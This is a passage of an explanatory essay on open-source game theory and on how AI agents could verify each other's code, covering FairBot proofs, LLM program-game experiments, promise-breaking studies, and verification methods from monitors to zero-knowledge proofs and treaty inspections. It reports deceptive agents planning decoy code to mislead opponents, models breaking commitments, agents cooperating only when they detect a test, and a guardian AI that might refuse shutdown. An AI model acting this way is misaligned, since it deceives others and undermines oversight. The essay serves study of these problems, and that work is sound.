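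Another program in the same paper cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will too". By the same kind of argument, two copies of this program cooperate with each other, even though each will cooperate only if the other does. They also cooperate with FairBot. Cooperation doesn't require certainty about the other program's action either. Critch and colleagues consider a version of FairBot that cooperates with probability *q* after proving that its opponent will cooperate with at least that probability. If *q* is 0.95, both cooperate at least 90% of the time.

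### Checking the results by computer

Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns FairBot into CupodBot and vice versa. Critch and colleagues suspected that when the two meet, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, but they couldn't prove it. The symmetry between the programs isn't enough to prove that they make opposite moves, because the proof system inside each program might not treat the two words alike, so swapping them might change the length of some proofs.

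Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved the problem by designing a proof system that treats the two moves alike. Under its axioms, one move has the number 0 and the other has the number 1, but which is which isn't specified. Swapping the moves throughout any valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length. So if both programs have the same search limit, either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeed, FairBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. If both fail, FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so both searches must fail. FairBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0, whatever the limit.

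Duclaux and colleagues also wrote their theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The code has about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas, and took about two months to write. The researchers designed the definitions and the overall structure, but AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step, so the agents' errors don't threaten the results. People only need to check that the definitions match the intended concepts.

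The work corrected an error by Critch and colleagues, who had described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other program will defect". They set readers an "easy" exercise about it, and their answer was that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. In fact, it defects against every program if its proof search is long enough. A proof that it will defect also proves the conditional, because a statement that begins "if I cooperate" is automatically true of a program that doesn't cooperate. Finding such a proof would therefore make the program defect. By Löb's theorem, it follows that the proof exists, whatever the opponent does. If experts can be wrong about a program of a few lines, designers of much larger agents can't rely on intuition to predict how their agents will treat each other.

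Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs and determined the outcome for 69 of the 78 possible pairs. The outcomes of the other nine depend on an unsolved question in logic. Some programs cooperate only when they search for a proof and fail to find one. To prove that such a program will cooperate, an opponent has to prove that no such proof exists below a certain length. Nobody knows whether the opponent can always do this within its own limit on proof length.

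The same unsolved question affects PrudentBot, whose second test often requires a proof that another program's search will fail. Barasz and colleagues could avoid this problem by adding an axiom because their programs had unlimited time. Duclaux and colleagues studied a PrudentBot with the same length limit for both tests. This version either cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself or defects against both, depending on the answer to the unsolved question. The theory therefore supports FairBot more firmly than PrudentBot when time is limited.

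### How many outcomes can be equilibria?

Programs can enforce many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved that, under some conditions on the programs, a program equilibrium can produce any set of payoffs that meets two requirements. The players must be able to produce those payoffs by choosing their moves independently, with or without randomness, and each player must get at least as much as it could secure even if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Game theorists call results like this folk theorems.

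In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always get at least 1 by defecting, so any achievable outcome that gives both players at least 1 can be an equilibrium. For example, A and B could agree that B always cooperates while A cooperates only 40% of the time. A's expected payoff is then 4.2 and B's is 1.2. Each player's program follows the agreement if the other player has submitted the agreed program, and otherwise defects. B may think this very unfair, but it would get at most 1 by submitting any other program.

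Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a similar theorem in 2010 for commitments in general, including those made by people. An earlier version of their work, *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, mentions contracts in which each side commits to keep the agreement if the other does, and shops that promise to match any competitor's price. If every shop makes this promise, none can win customers by undercutting the others, so the shops can cooperate at their customers' expense by all charging what a monopolist would.

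Tennenholtz's proof uses programs that, like CliqueBot, compare source code, so its equilibria are just as fragile. Cooper and colleagues asked whether programs that simulate each other could reach the same outcomes more robustly. The simplest approach fails with three or more players because the simulations multiply. If each of three programs runs both of the others with probability 0.9, every run starts 1.8 new ones on average, and the simulations may never end.

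Their solution is to give all the programs the same list of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If there are none, it moves at once. Otherwise it runs all the programs with one or more numbers removed from the front of the list. Each layer of simulation therefore has a shorter count than the one above, so the process must end. Each program can also look back over the simulated moves, as if the players had already played several rounds, and punish whoever defected first. The same simulations recur, so the programs can save a lot of time by storing the results.

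With shared random numbers, these programs can achieve any outcome that gives every player strictly more than the others could hold it down to. Without shared random numbers, they cannot achieve some of Tennenholtz's outcomes. Cooper and colleagues use the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces, who get 10 each if they all cooperate. The first pirate can get 14 by running off with more than his share, unless both of the others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9. The others can also punish him by running off themselves, which leaves him with nothing if he stays honest.

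Suppose the first pirate submits a program that cheats three-quarters of the time. The other two programs can detect this only through their own simulations, which use separate random numbers. Each therefore punishes him about three-quarters of the time, but not necessarily when he cheats or when the other punishes him. Even if they choose the best punishment, he expects about 10.66 gold pieces, more than the 10 he would get by being honest. Cooper and colleagues proved that, under a mild condition that rules out programs designed to run forever, programs that rely only on simulation cannot secure full cooperation here without shared random numbers. It is still unknown exactly which outcomes such programs can reach.

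Parties that can agree on a trusted source of random numbers can therefore use code-reading to enforce almost any deal they all prefer to no deal. But they still have to choose the deal, as in the construction-service game. If A submits a program that accepts only the 4.2 to 1.2 split and B submits FairBot, both programs defect and each player gets 1.

FairBot works well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because mutual cooperation is such an obvious goal. Barasz and colleagues acknowledged that in other games, similar programs would not help the players solve the coordination or bargaining problems they would still face. They thought it much harder to imagine three agents who can read each other's source code agreeing on how to divide a prize, if they would lose it unless a majority accepted the split.

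## What have experiments with AI systems shown?

The theorems about program games mostly concern programs of a few lines, which researchers designed to make proofs possible. Until language models could read and write programs, it was hard to test what AI systems would do with each other's code.

### Can a language model predict a strategy from its code?

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could predict a program's behavior from its code. They used 239 Python programs from a public library, each a strategy for the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same players meet for several rounds and can react to earlier moves. A model read one program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers then ran the program to check the prediction.

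A model might simply recognise a well-known strategy by its name, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also made two disguised versions of each program. For the "masked" version they deleted the comments and gave the classes meaningless names. For the "obfuscated" version they also scrambled the names of the functions and variables, which left little but the logic. Some of the results were:

| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
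|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The disguises made little difference to the best models, so they were probably following the logic. They did worse on the 85 strategies that use random numbers.

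This task was easier than FairBot's. FairBot has to know how a program will treat FairBot itself, and a program that cooperates with a pushover may still defect against an agent that reads its code. The programs were also short, averaging 76 lines with a maximum of 278. An error rate of one in eight is tolerable in a game played for points, but not when a mistake could mean destruction.

Still, an agent may be able to make a good guess about how another agent will behave even when it can't prove it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as "approximate interpreters" of other agents' code, because the exact methods are hard to use in practice.

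The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are much better at working with code. Superintelligent agents may still fail to understand each other, because the agents writing the code will have improved too, and some may try to avoid being understood.

### Agents that write programs for each other

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner next had pairs of agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. Each pairing had ten runs of ten "meta-rounds". In each meta-round, each agent wrote a program, and the two programs then played a game in which each could read the other's current code. Before writing its next program, an agent could study the opponent's previous one and the results so far.

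The two games were a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

The researchers gave the agents three different goals. Maximisers tried to get the highest score they could. Cooperative agents also aimed for a high score, but had instructions not to deceive or harm their opponents. Deceptive agents were allowed to mislead their opponents, including through the code.

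Maximisers, deceptive agents and cooperative agents all generally scored best against cooperative agents. The maximisers and deceptive agents took some points from the cooperative ones, but the losses were moderate. Deceptive agents didn't substantially outscore their opponents in either game. Maximisers did best in the Coin Game.

In GPT-4o's comparisons of each new program with the opponent's previous one, cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation and rarely tried to exploit their opponents. Deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often and were the only ones to make much use of feints, which are pieces of code designed mainly to mislead. Maximisers mixed attack and defence. After the first meta-round, only 9.9% of new programs showed no link to the opponent's previous program.

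In one Coin Game run, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always followed the same greedy rule. It planned to write a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply, and to hide this behind a decoy function and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program did predict the opponent's moves, but it contained neither the decoy nor the comment. Anyone reading it could have seen what it did, though a more capable agent might have managed to hide this.

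The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first meta-round and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which depend only on the opponent's past moves. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play, which can sustain cooperation without access to the opponent's code.

A smaller experiment addressed CliqueBot's main weakness, which is that it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked pairs of DeepSeek-V3 agents to write programs that would cooperate with similar programs, without consulting each other about the code. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of their moves. After rounds in which both cooperated, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. But the instructions suggested cooperating at first and using a strategy such as tit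 for tat when in doubt, which could produce much the same result without comparing code. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) also reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated populations in which agents with above-average scores become more common, to see which goals would survive in the long run. In the Coin Game, maximisers took over regardless of the starting mix. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. So open code didn't ensure that the cooperative goal would survive.

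Both games have an obvious cooperative outcome. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2020) describes an earlier experiment that also included a game without one. The players were reinforcement learners, programs that adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they get. Each could predict how the other would respond to it and how its own behaviour would change what the other learned. To stop them from predicting each other endlessly, Hutter had each learner ignore its opponent with a small probability, much as ε-grounded FairBot does.

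These learners reliably reached mutual cooperation in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They had trouble in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Transparency helped the learners enforce cooperation but didn't settle who should get the better deal. In Chicken, each tried to push the other into giving way, and they sometimes ended up with the worst outcome for both. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner summarise the study as showing that transparent learners don't converge on cooperation, but that problem arose in Chicken, not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

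### How much do agents need to know about each other?

Real agents may know something about each other without being able to read all of each other's code. Duclaux and colleagues studied this case by simulating eight simple programs, none of which used a language model. Four were FairBot, CupodBot, a constant cooperator and a constant defector. The other four simulated their opponents. Each program got 2 points if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 3 and the other got −1.

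When the programs had full information, some equilibria had full cooperation, some had full defection, and in one both players cooperated about 61% of the time. Duclaux and colleagues then simulated evolution from 1,000 random starting populations, with successful programs becoming more common. Every population ended in full cooperation.

FairBot survived in all 1,000 runs. In 955 of them, it shared the population with the constant cooperator and with a program that copies whatever its opponent would do to a constant cooperator. These three always cooperate with each other, so they earn the same. However, defectors could exploit a population of constant cooperators but not a population of FairBots.

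The result depends somewhat on which programs are available. When Duclaux and colleagues added two "trolls", each designed to defect against one particular program, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. One troll gave defectors an advantage by cooperating even with the constant defector while defecting against FairBot. The result also depends slightly on the answer to the unsolved question in logic. The main results assume one of the two possible answers. Under the other, 95.9% of populations starting from the original eight programs reached full cooperation.

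In the simulations with partial information, a program received a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing. Programs similar to the real opponent got higher probabilities. The program worked out which of the eight it would cooperate with, and cooperated if their combined probability reached a set level of caution. With a caution of 0.8, for example, it had to be at least 80% sure that it was facing one of those programs.

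Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removed, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A transparency of 0.5 is roughly like narrowing eight equally likely candidates to three. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation could be an equilibrium, both when the information reflected similarities in the programs' behaviour and when it reflected similarities in their code.

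| Caution | Information about behaviour | Information about code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Evolving populations switched from defection to cooperation at the same thresholds. With a caution of 0.8 and information about behaviour, every population ended in defection at a transparency of 0.47 and in full cooperation at 0.48. Below the thresholds, populations almost always ended in defection, though in a few narrow ranges they kept cycling, with mutual cooperation about 20% of the time. Under the other answer to the question in logic, high transparency still led to cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

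The exact thresholds are specific to these eight programs, but the link between caution and transparency probably matters beyond them, because caution should depend on the stakes. In Dai's construction-service game, a player that faced destruction if cheated had to be about 98% sure the service was honest. That level of caution falls between the last two rows of the table, where the programs needed most or all of the information about each other. Superintelligent agents that could lose everything might therefore need far more transparency than agents playing for points.

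The kind of information that agents have about each other also matters. Duclaux and colleagues proved that transparency adds no equilibrium outcomes to those of the original game if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to its opponent but acts differently, and the players don't randomise between programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. For example, one agent might learn a great deal about another by testing it on a thousand sample problems. But if the other agent can tell a test from the real interaction, it can cooperate in every test and still defect in the real interaction.

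### Do AI agents keep promises and contracts?

Language models often break promises that nobody enforces. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often groups of identical agents broke their stated commitments over ten rounds of various games. Llama agents broke about 10% of their commitments in a game about a shared resource and about 99% in a game about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded, so a model's record in one game may be a poor guide to its behavior in another. In a game about paying into a common fund, Claude agents broke all their commitments in the first round but 8% in the last.

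*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) likewise reports that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest. But the researchers chose the promises, so the models were breaking commitments they hadn't made themselves.

Several experiments have tested arrangements that might make cooperation more reliable. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared some of them using six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It left program games to future work, but two of the arrangements it tested resemble proposals for replacing a guardian.

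With contracts, the agents could agree to payments that depended on what each did. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, players got 2 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected, while a lone defector got 3 and the other player got 0. If a contract makes any defector pay the other player 2, a player gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, whatever the other does.

With mediators, an agent could let a program with a publicly known plan choose its move. The mediator could cooperate for both agents if both delegated, and defect for an agent that delegated alone. This is very similar to Dai's construction-service game, except that the agents hand over a single decision instead of all their resources.

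Every agent proposed a contract or mediator, and a vote decided which proposal to use. The table gives average payoffs across four games, on a scale where 0 means everybody defects and 1 means everybody cooperates. The last column shows the payoffs after simulated evolution favoured the more successful models.

| Arrangement | All six models equally common | After evolution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
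| Repeated play | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without any arrangement, the newer models nearly always defected, and only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games. In theory, all three arrangements can support full cooperation, so the differences between them came from how the models used them. For instance, GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often did not hand their decisions to the mediator when they should have. Cooperation increased as the weaker models disappeared, which is encouraging for more capable agents.

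In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested agreements that took longer to carry out. Two copies of the same model each had to cross a board of red and blue squares, giving up a chip that matched the square's colour at every step. One had red chips and the other had blue, so they often needed each other's help. They could promise to supply chips for each other's later moves, but were free to break the promise.

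On average, the agents failed to keep 32% of these promises, in some cases because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for a small Qwen model. When the agents could also negotiate a contract that a computer carried out, their combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum.

Contracts in ordinary language, which another AI model interpreted during the game, worked less well. On boards where each player needed the other's chips, both players reached the goal 46% of the time with these contracts, compared with 61% without a contract and 79% with an automatic contract. The agents seemed to rely too heavily on what they had already agreed, and turned down further trades they needed.

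On boards where only one player needed help, automatic contracts raised that player's average score by 68% but didn't significantly change the stronger player's score. The agents often agreed to cover the same number of squares for each other, even though one had much less to gain. Superintelligent agents in the stronger position would probably bargain harder or refuse to sign.

All the successful contracts also had an enforcer. The game software moved the chips automatically and gave a score of zero to any agent that couldn't supply the chips it owed. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiment, the software made the payments and carried out the mediator's plan. Even in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's program games, the researchers' computer ran exactly the code that each agent's opponent could read. The agents never had to check that the code was the same, and they couldn't run anything else.

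## How could one agent know what another is really running?

Suppose B sends A the text of FairBot, and A studies it and finds nothing wrong. No trusted computer runs their programs, as one did in the experiments, so all A has received is a file. Before relying on it, A needs answers to four questions:

- Does B's machine run this text, or something else?
- Does B have other copies of itself, or resources that this program doesn't control?
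- Does the code do what B claims? This is easy to check for a few lines of FairBot, but B's real code may include billions of numbers.
- Will B still be running the same code tomorrow?

### Could B fake any code it sends?

In one online debate, a commenter argued that an agent has no reason to believe the code another agent shows it, because the code could be fake. More advanced agents would produce better fakes, so each would always suspect the other. The commenter had once concluded that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war unless they are copies of each other, but admitted that this was too strong.

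A program's text can't prove anything about the machine it supposedly runs on. What a machine runs is a physical fact, so agent A has to learn what agent B is running by observation. A could attach instruments to B's processors, read out the memory and reconstruct the code. But A would have to be sure that the instruments were reading the right processors and that the readings were genuine, and B owns everything they are attached to. If B is spread over thousands of sites, A also has no single machine to inspect.

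Joint construction, which Freeman and Dai proposed, avoids the problem. A watches a new machine being built, so nobody has to prove what an old agent is. The old B can be opaque and dishonest, as long as it hands over everything it has to the new machine. A still has to check the components, the design, and whether B has handed over everything.

### Hidden copies and resources

B could keep detailed logs and let A compare them at any time with the agreed code and with B's behaviour. As one forum writer pointed out, good logs might convince A that B is running the agreed code, but not that B is running nothing else. That is much harder to show, and it requires A to know how much computing power B has.

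The same writer suggested using this knowledge to tie up B's spare computing power. If B has 100 units and the agreed program needs 60, A could require B to spend the other 40 on puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check, leaving nothing for secret work. Another commenter objected that A would also need to know how efficiently B can solve the puzzles, since a faster method would free some of the 40 units. B would also be vulnerable while working on them. The writer accepted that the idea was better suited to a short negotiation, or to a feudal lord who wants to keep vassals too busy to plot, than to a lasting deal between equals.

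A could also count whatever B might use to run or support a copy, such as chips, factories and power plants, but it would miss any it didn't know where to look for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and concluded that finding hidden chips would be the first task to become unmanageable as a violation came to need less computing power. Small sites look like ordinary buildings, and there are far more of them to check. The research group Epoch AI had located the data centres housing about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it had looked only for large data centres. It had traced 15.7 million chips to their corporate owners. Hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, had no known owner.

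Those inspectors are looking for large groups of chips, whereas a merging agent might have to rule out a single stored copy of B, which could be tiny. But a lone copy without factories or energy is a much smaller threat than a hidden fleet if the successor already controls nearly everything and would notice the copy growing. A may therefore be able to settle for evidence that B has kept no significant resources, which is easier to get than evidence that it has kept no copy.

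### Does Rice's theorem rule out checking code?

Once A knows which code is running, it still has to work out what the code will do. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 seems to make this impossible. It states that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

If A had a checker that could always tell whether a program will ever defect, A could also use it to tell whether any given program Q will ever finish. A would write a larger program that runs Q without making any moves, then defects if Q finishes, and check whether the larger program ever defects. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell whether every program will finish, so A's checker cannot exist.

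A can refuse to deal with any program it doesn't understand, so it doesn't need a checker that works on all programs. Many programs are easy to understand, such as one that always defects. If B wants the deal, it has a reason to choose a design that A can check.

One commenter compared this to airport security. A traveller can get through by hiding contraband cleverly or by not carrying any. The people who design the checkpoint don't have to be smarter than every traveller, as long as they make hiding contraband harder than not carrying any. Another commenter replied that the stakes are completely different, because an agent that wrongly trusts another may be destroyed, and that an agent can't foresee every trick of a mind it doesn't understand. This objection is serious when A inspects a machine that B designed alone, but weaker when A and B build the machine together, because A can reject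 any part whose purpose isn't clear.

A design that is easy to check may be less capable. *Constructability*, for example, proposes building AI systems as plain code in separate modules, with automatic tests of each module and a record of where and why each change was made. If such systems turned out weaker than neural networks, parties that rebuilt themselves this way would be at a disadvantage against outsiders. They could avoid some of this disadvantage by each sending a small negotiating program instead of rebuilding their whole minds. A would then check the code of B's negotiator instead of B's whole mind, but it would also need evidence that the negotiator will control B's resources.

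### Why are neural networks so much harder to check?

The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, in which a fairly short program performs simple operations on enormous tables of numbers. Those numbers determine nearly everything that matters about the system's behaviour. Marcellino saw this as a problem for the idea that superintelligences could prove things about each other's source code, since it isn't clear that anyone could do the necessary computations for a neural network. Someone replied that superintelligences far into rapid self-improvement may not be neural networks. That may well be right, but the first agents to face the problem probably will be neural networks.

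Developers don't write a model's numbers themselves. They decide how it learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. This limits what joint construction can achieve. A and B could agree on the training data for their successor, watch every training step and inspect every chip, and still not know what goals the successor had learned.

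Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system always meets an exact specification. For neural networks, it works only on narrow questions. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between verification tools. In one typical task, a tool must either prove that a network that reads handwritten digits gives the same answer for every image within a certain distance of a given one, or find an image that changes the answer. The paper still describes the verification of neural networks as an open problem.

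Even if A could verify larger networks, it would still have no precise statement to prove about B. The properties in the contest are exact statements about a network's inputs and outputs, and nobody yet knows how to write "keeps its agreements" in that form.

The contest also showed that a proof about a network may not hold when a computer runs it, because many verification methods treat the network's numbers as exact, whereas computers round them. In a borderline case, the rounding can change the result. The organisers had to specify the software versions and the type of processor to make their judgements repeatable.

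Another approach, mechanistic interpretability, is to study a trained network's internal workings to find out how they produce its behaviour. By mid-2024, researchers could extract recognisable features from models with billions of parameters. But Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen, and that partial understanding can create false confidence. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, explained why an interpretability team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to work it could test on practical safety tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, one family of interpretability methods mostly did no better than simpler techniques at jobs such as lie detection, though the field has recently become exciting again.

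So in 2026 people can work out some of what a network is doing, but not nearly enough for one party to stake its survival on another's values. Superintelligent agents would presumably be better at this. One commenter doubted that greater intelligence would help, because whatever makes it hard for humans to confirm an AI's goals also makes it hard for two AIs to confirm each other's. If a complete method existed, the commenter added, humans would probably have used it to make the first AIs safe. That doesn't follow if AIs discover the method later, but anyone who expects AIs to verify each other easily should still explain why humans couldn't have done the same.

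### Will the code stay the same?

By inspecting B, A learns only what B is running at the time. B could install something else afterward, and in principle anyone with full physical control of a machine can change what it runs. A merger offers more protection than an exchange of code, because the old agents no longer have the resources to alter their successor. But the successor can alter itself, and one that never improved its code might eventually fall behind a rival.

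The successor could demand a proof that each new version will keep the same goals. But Löb's theorem, which allows two FairBots to cooperate, also implies that a consistent set of axioms can't prove the general principle that whatever it proves is true. So the successor can't conclude that a new version will be safe just because that version will act only on what it proves from the same axioms, and needs some other reason to trust the new version.

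*Trustworthy Computing*, a forum post from 2018, relies on repeated inspection instead. It imagines a group of perhaps 20 AIs with similar abilities that run on shared computers. They rely on four kinds of program:

- The Gateway decides which programs may run on the shared computers, using fixed rules that the members have agreed.
- A Monitor reads the code and internal data of one member and reports any breach of the agreed standards.
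- The Watcher looks for AIs on computers outside the system.
- The Sheriff deals with any AI that breaks the rules.

When a new AI applies to join, everyone reads the code of the Monitor that will watch it. The newcomer and the existing members each send the Gateway a signed message approving the code. The newcomer then writes a version of itself that the Monitor can understand, and the Gateway runs this version once the Monitor has approved it. After a fixed number of days, a more capable Monitor takes over. The newcomer builds an unbroken record showing that it complied at the start and hasn't changed itself in a way its Monitor couldn't follow.

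The newcomer wasn't there when the others built the system, so it may fear a trap. The post's author later suggested that the founders film people at several sites starting the system from published code, and spread the recordings so widely that even a very capable AI would struggle to find and alter every copy. Newcomers could also inspect machines at random. They could discount the founders' promises according to how much doubt remained, so they wouldn't need complete proof.

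The scheme works only if the members stay close in ability. If one of them suddenly became a thousand times more efficient, the others might not be able to stop it even with nearly all their resources combined. The post describes the Sheriff as the hardest part. To defeat a fast-improving rogue, the Sheriff has to improve even faster, and it may become too complex for the members to check. It might then refuse to shut down afterward. The post expresses the hope that a program with one short task would be easier to trust than a permanent ruler, but the members would still depend on a guardian until the task was done.

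### Evidence that doesn't expose the code

B may not want A to read its code. Several existing tools could let B prove something about what it is running while revealing very little else, but each requires A to trust something other than B.

One method is hardware attestation, in which the chip running an agent reports what code it has loaded. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside the chip. When the chip loads a program, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the code that would almost certainly change if anyone altered a single character, and signs the hash with its key. The other agent compares this hash with the hash of the agreed code and checks the signature using information the manufacturer publishes.

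A has to trust that the manufacturer built the chip as described and kept the key secret, and that nobody has extracted the key since. If B made the chip, the signature gives A no more assurance than B's word.

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) discusses a related commercial technology, confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is using it. Harack thinks it is already good enough for checking commercial AI models. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated how organisations can inspect code together and then run it on each other's private data without seeing the data. But Harack wouldn't assume that the technology could protect state secrets from a great power, because its designers didn't have such an opponent in mind. Superintelligent agents would probably be even more dangerous opponents.

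Another tool is the zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Suppose B has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to A, who is colour-blind. A hides them, secretly decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. B then says whether A swapped them. If the balls were identical, B could only guess, and would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, A can be confident that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

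Cryptographers can construct similar proofs about computations. B could publish a fingerprint of its program and later prove that the program with that fingerprint produced a particular decision, without revealing the code. These proofs usually assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve. Nobody has proved that they are, and a superintelligent agent might find a solution that humans have missed. The proof also covers only the computation, so it doesn't show that B's factories and ships will carry out the decision, or that B isn't also running a different program.

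Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate something from their private data without showing the data to each other. Suppose A, B and C have 20, 35 and 50 warships and want to know the total. A picks three random-looking numbers that add up to 20, such as 61, −48 and 7. It keeps one and sends one to each of the others. B and C do the same with their own counts. Each party then adds the three numbers it holds and announces the result. The announced results add up to 105, but no party has seen another's count.

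If B and C pool their information, they can work out how many ships A has. More advanced protocols can calculate almost anything, but they need either enough honest participants or a hard mathematical problem. Two parties can't rely on an honest majority, and in some protocols one of them can stop as soon as it has the answer and leave the other without it. The calculation also can't verify the data. If B has 70 ships and enters 35, the total will be wrong.

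### The cost of being readable

An agent that lets others read all its code becomes predictable, which can put it at a disadvantage. Suppose two AIs submit sealed bids for a construction contract that will go to the lower bidder. If A can work out from B's code that B will bid $90 million, A can bid one dollar less and win.

The same thing can happen when two parties bargain over a merger. In the earlier example of the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI, the thumbtack AI could expect 36% of the universe from war, and Nash's solution gave it 41%. If the thumbtack AI's code shows that it would accept anything better than war, the paperclip AI can make a final offer of 37% and keep 63%. But if the code shows that it would reject anything below 41%, being readable helps the thumbtack AI, because the paperclip AI can see that a low offer will fail. Disclosure therefore most harms a party that would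 accept much less than it demands.

A full copy of B's code is in effect a copy of B, which A could run thousands of times to learn how B reacts to different offers. B could insist that A reveal its code too, but this wouldn't protect whichever of them had more to hide.

The negotiating programs could meet in a closed environment that releases only the agreement they reach. In a similar proposal, each party privately gives a language model on secure hardware the terms it would accept. The model reports whether a deal is possible and, if not, deletes everything. Both arrangements protect the parties' secrets only if the hardware is trustworthy, and neither prevents a party from lying about its limits to get better terms.

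The verifier may need secrecy too. Harack points out that a developer that knows exactly which tests its AI system will face can prepare the system to pass them while defeating their purpose. Some tests would also be dangerous to publish, such as those that measure knowledge of biological weapons.

### How would countries verify an AI agreement?

Governments that want to limit AI development face a similar problem, and researchers have worked out possible solutions in much more detail. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe in *Verification for International AI Governance* that whether states can agree on such limits may depend on how well they can verify compliance.

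Most of the proposals involve counting chips and computations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would ban training any AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations. Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring. To enforce these limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how people use them. Inspectors wouldn't have to know any AI system's goals, which is an advantage because Scher and colleagues consider the inner workings of current models effectively opaque.

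*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of rules. Inspectors would check that a country's declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and that it has no large undeclared ones. Once they knew which model a country had trained, they could also test it, for example to see how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. These tests measure a model's abilities and behaviour, but two parties planning a merger would also need to know its goals.

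Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

Combining several checks can greatly reduce the chance of trusting a cheat. Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that B is cheating, and each check catches a cheat 80% of the time and never accuses an honest party. If B passes one check, the chance that it is cheating falls to about 2.2%, which is still slightly too high for the player in Dai's construction-service game who faced destruction if cheated. If B passes three independent checks, the chance falls below 0.1%. But if the same weakness would let a cheat through all three, the extra checks don't help.

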